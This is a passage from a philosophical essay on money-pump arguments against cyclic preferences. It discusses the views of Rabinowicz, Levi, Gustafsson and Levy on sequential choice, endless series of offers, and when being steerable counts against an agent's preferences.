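Rabinowicz's comparison with a married couple, who lost money to a dealer although neither had cyclic preferences, also applies to bets. Suppose the wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about some claim. The bookmaker can sell today's two bets to her and then buy tomorrow's bet from him. Rabinowicz cites a proof by Donald Gillies that a bookmaker can always find bets that exploit a group whose members bet independently, unless they all have the same degrees of belief. If being exploitable in this way were a sign of irrationality, two business partners who disagreed about the chance of rain would be irrational.

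The couple lose because each of them decides separately. According to Rabinowicz, a single person loses to a money pump for the same reason, since she decides about each offer as it arrives instead of deciding about all of them together. If the professor had to answer all the dean's offers in one decision, he wouldn't choose the answers that leave him with the same job and less money.

Rabinowicz therefore thinks that pumps support only the conditional advice that an agent who will make decisions one at a time had better avoid cycles. This advice is useful, because deciding everything in advance takes effort and may be impossible for someone who can't control what she will do later. But it treats orderly preferences as a precaution against exploitation. In his paper on Levi, Rabinowicz still says that transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, though he doesn't think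 pumps can establish that it is one.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought money pumps show even less. He held that the professor never chooses an option when a better one is open to him, because he can't secure A at the dean's first offer. Levi compared the professor's payment to a tax on cyclic preferences. He thought rationality doesn't require giving up a preference to avoid a tax, which he likened to deciding that the grapes one can't reach are sour.

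The comparison with a tax leaves out that the professor can avoid paying. A wine drinker cannot buy a bottle in the shop without paying the tax on it, whereas the professor could keep A for free by refusing three offers, each of which he is able to refuse when it comes.

Rabinowicz answers Levi by changing the example. In his version, the professor could settle all his answers at the start, but never thinks of doing so and takes the offers as they come. Refusing every offer is then one of his options, and it is better than what he does. Levi replies that the professor's mistake is to ignore some of his options, so his preferences aren't to blame.

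Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because people ignore some of their options in almost every decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't consider every combination of umbrella, coat and route. Rabinowicz suggests a weaker requirement, that if an agent considers an action, and other available actions are better whatever happens, she should also consider at least one of those. The professor meets this requirement even though he only ever considers whether to accept the present offer, because whether refusing every offer is better than accepting this one depends on what else he does.

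The professor can be exploited only if her preferences are cyclic and she makes her decisions separately, so one could blame either. Gustafsson can blame the cycle because he accepts separability, the view that each choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. If that view is right, rationality requires the professor to take her decisions one at a time, and only her preferences can be criticised. Defenders of resolute choice reject separability, so they can blame the way she decides.

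### Offers that keep improving

Some critics object that Unexploitability is too strict, because an endless series of offers can trap an agent whose preferences are faultless. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, among others, have studied such traps.

In the version Gustafsson discusses, an agent starts with A, and a dealer makes her an endless series of offers of more money. The dealer can get through the whole series by making each offer in half the time of the one before. She can stop at any time and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give all the money back and pay a fee. At every point, it seems better to take one more payment than to stop. If she always does so, she ends up with A−, which is A minus the fee.

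Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that she would accept all the others. Accepting would then lead to A−, while refusing would leave her with A. She should therefore refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer.

Gustafsson needs another principle to show that rationality doesn't even permit her to accept every offer. Under this principle, an agent shouldn't choose an option if choosing it could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could lead to A−, which is worse than the A she would get by refusing. So she shouldn't accept the first offer, which again contradicts the supposition.

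Neither argument shows when she should stop. A rule of always ending such a series at once wouldn't protect her, because the dealer could begin by offering to leave her alone for slightly less than the final fee, and the rule would then require her to pay.

Gustafsson only sketches an answer. The agent should consider her possible reasons for acting and discard any that would no longer convince her when the time came. This rules out a plan to stop after exactly a thousand payments, because at that point she would have no more reason to stop than she would one payment later. "Don't pay for what you can have for free" would still convince her, so she ends up with A.

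She has then passed up free money, but she would have passed up some wherever she stopped. This is why Gustafsson counts only exploitation, and not the failure to collect a benefit, as a sign of irrationality.

His argument depends heavily on this distinction, and it is not obvious that it should matter so much. An agent who leaves with A when she could have had A and $1,000 has given up far more than the professor, who loses $20. Gustafsson's descriptions of outcomes are supposed to include everything an agent cares about. If she cares only about her job and her money, it is hard to see why it should matter whether she began with the better outcome or merely had the chance to get it. Rabinowicz remarks that one might think it just as bad to miss a sure benefit as to accept a sure loss. Gustafsson says that giving an exploiter something for nothing seems to be a separate worry.

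One could avoid the problem by considering only series of offers that end. If no chance events are involved, someone with a stable, complete and transitive ranking who reasons backward through such a series always gets the best available result, and the professor doesn't. But this restriction fits badly with Preferential Invulnerability, on which a single possible situation is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. To defend the restriction, one would have to argue that endless series are impossible or too strange to test anyone's rationality.

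### One choice from all three options

If the exploiter only reveals a flaw that the professor already has, it should be possible to describe the flaw without mentioning the exploiter. Gustafsson tried to do this in a 2013 article, which Levy discusses. Like Davidson and his co-authors, he considered a single choice from all three contracts. Whichever contract the professor takes, he will prefer another. Nobody is trading with him, so it doesn't matter that exploiters are rare or that he could anticipate one. Levi also thought this was the real objection to cyclic preferences and that it made money pumps unnecessary.

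Levy replies, much as Rabinowicz does for benign cycles, that preferences between two options at a time don't settle what to choose from all three. Forcing the professor to choose doesn't show that he would be dissatisfied with his choice. Maurice, for example, could happily choose Rome from all three of his options, because going there would make him seem cultured and not cowardly. Gustafsson's argument works if anyone who ever chooses one option over another must never choose the second when the first is available. Levy finds that rule implausible for people like Maurice.

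He adds that the version without an exploiter faces objections similar to those against the original pump. Preferences often depend on what else is available, so cases in which a cycle would leave someone dissatisfied with every option may be as rare as exploiters. Someone who does face such a case can avoid the problem by choosing differently, for instance at random. Levy concludes only that removing the exploiter hasn't strengthened the argument against cyclic preferences, not that such preferences are rational.

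His reply is less convincing for the professor than for Maurice. The professor prefers A to B because of the rank, and A has the same rank whether or not C is on the desk. If he is content to take B when all three are available, he should be able to say what has changed. But the argument from a single choice has another weakness, which is that it applies equally to the woman with the card. Whatever number she writes, she prefers another, and we don't think her preferences are at fault. Gustafsson's later book denies that ending up with less than one could have had is always a sign of irrationality, so he can no longer rely on that assumption here.

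### When being steerable counts against an agent

An agent can be steered even if she has no preference cycle, and sometimes this makes her exploitable. Rabinowicz describes a money pump, which he credits to the philosopher Bruno Verbeek, that works on people whose preferences between pairs of options are transitive.

Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad when those are the only choices. If the menu also lists a smaller salad at the same price, the full salad looks like a bargain and she prefers it to the soup. She starts with a voucher for the full salad. A waiter charges her 50 cents to exchange it for a soup voucher, then shows her the longer menu and gives her 10 cents to change back. She ends up with her original voucher and 40 cents less.

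If she didn't know about the longer menu, she has only lost to someone who knew more. If she knew what was coming and paid anyway, her choices are hard to defend, unless she learned something new about the food from the longer menu. She can protect herself by looking ahead, because she will see that the first exchange leads back to the salad.

The satisficer's loss usually depends on what she doesn't know. Suppose seeing another flat would take an afternoon, which she values at $50. An excellent flat would be worth $400 more to her than the good one she has just seen, and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the next flat is excellent. Another viewing would gain her $40 on average, which is less than the afternoon is worth to her, so she is right to stop. If the letting agent knows that the next flat is excellent, he has steered her to a worse one, but she hasn't made a mistake. If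 she knew it too, and still stopped because the first flat had met her threshold, she would be giving up a net gain of $350.

Her knowledge of the letting agent also matters. Taking the first good flat may be sensible when the order is random. If she learns that he earns more on the good flat and always shows it first, its early place is no longer a coincidence, and she has more reason to keep looking. The travel agents who so often booked the first flight on the screen were in a similar position. Their shortcut saves time when the list is neutral, but it can cost customers money when an airline controls the order.

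In other cases the controller can decide the result without making the agent worse off, as he can with the owner of the Fabergé egg if her policy is to keep whatever she has. This gives her no reason to change her preferences or her policy.

The tenant who shortlists the cheapest flat and the largest one has a reason to change something, because a letting agent can steer her to the middle flat. She can keep her preferences and always take the cheapest flat on her shortlist. She will then end up with the cheapest flat overall, whatever order the agent presents the flats in.

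A preference cycle is harder to protect from exploitation. A controller who knows how the agent chooses can get her to take any of three options in a cycle, and neither more information nor more careful reasoning about her later choices prevents this. To avoid it, she has to give up the cycle, or find a way to choose from all the options together and then keep to her choice when she would rather swap.

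Being steerable therefore counts most clearly against an agent's preferences when she would end up with something she likes less even if she knew the whole scheme and had thought it through. If a little more information or thought would have prevented the loss, being steerable counts instead against the way she chooses, but only if getting that information or doing that thinking would have been less of a burden than the loss.
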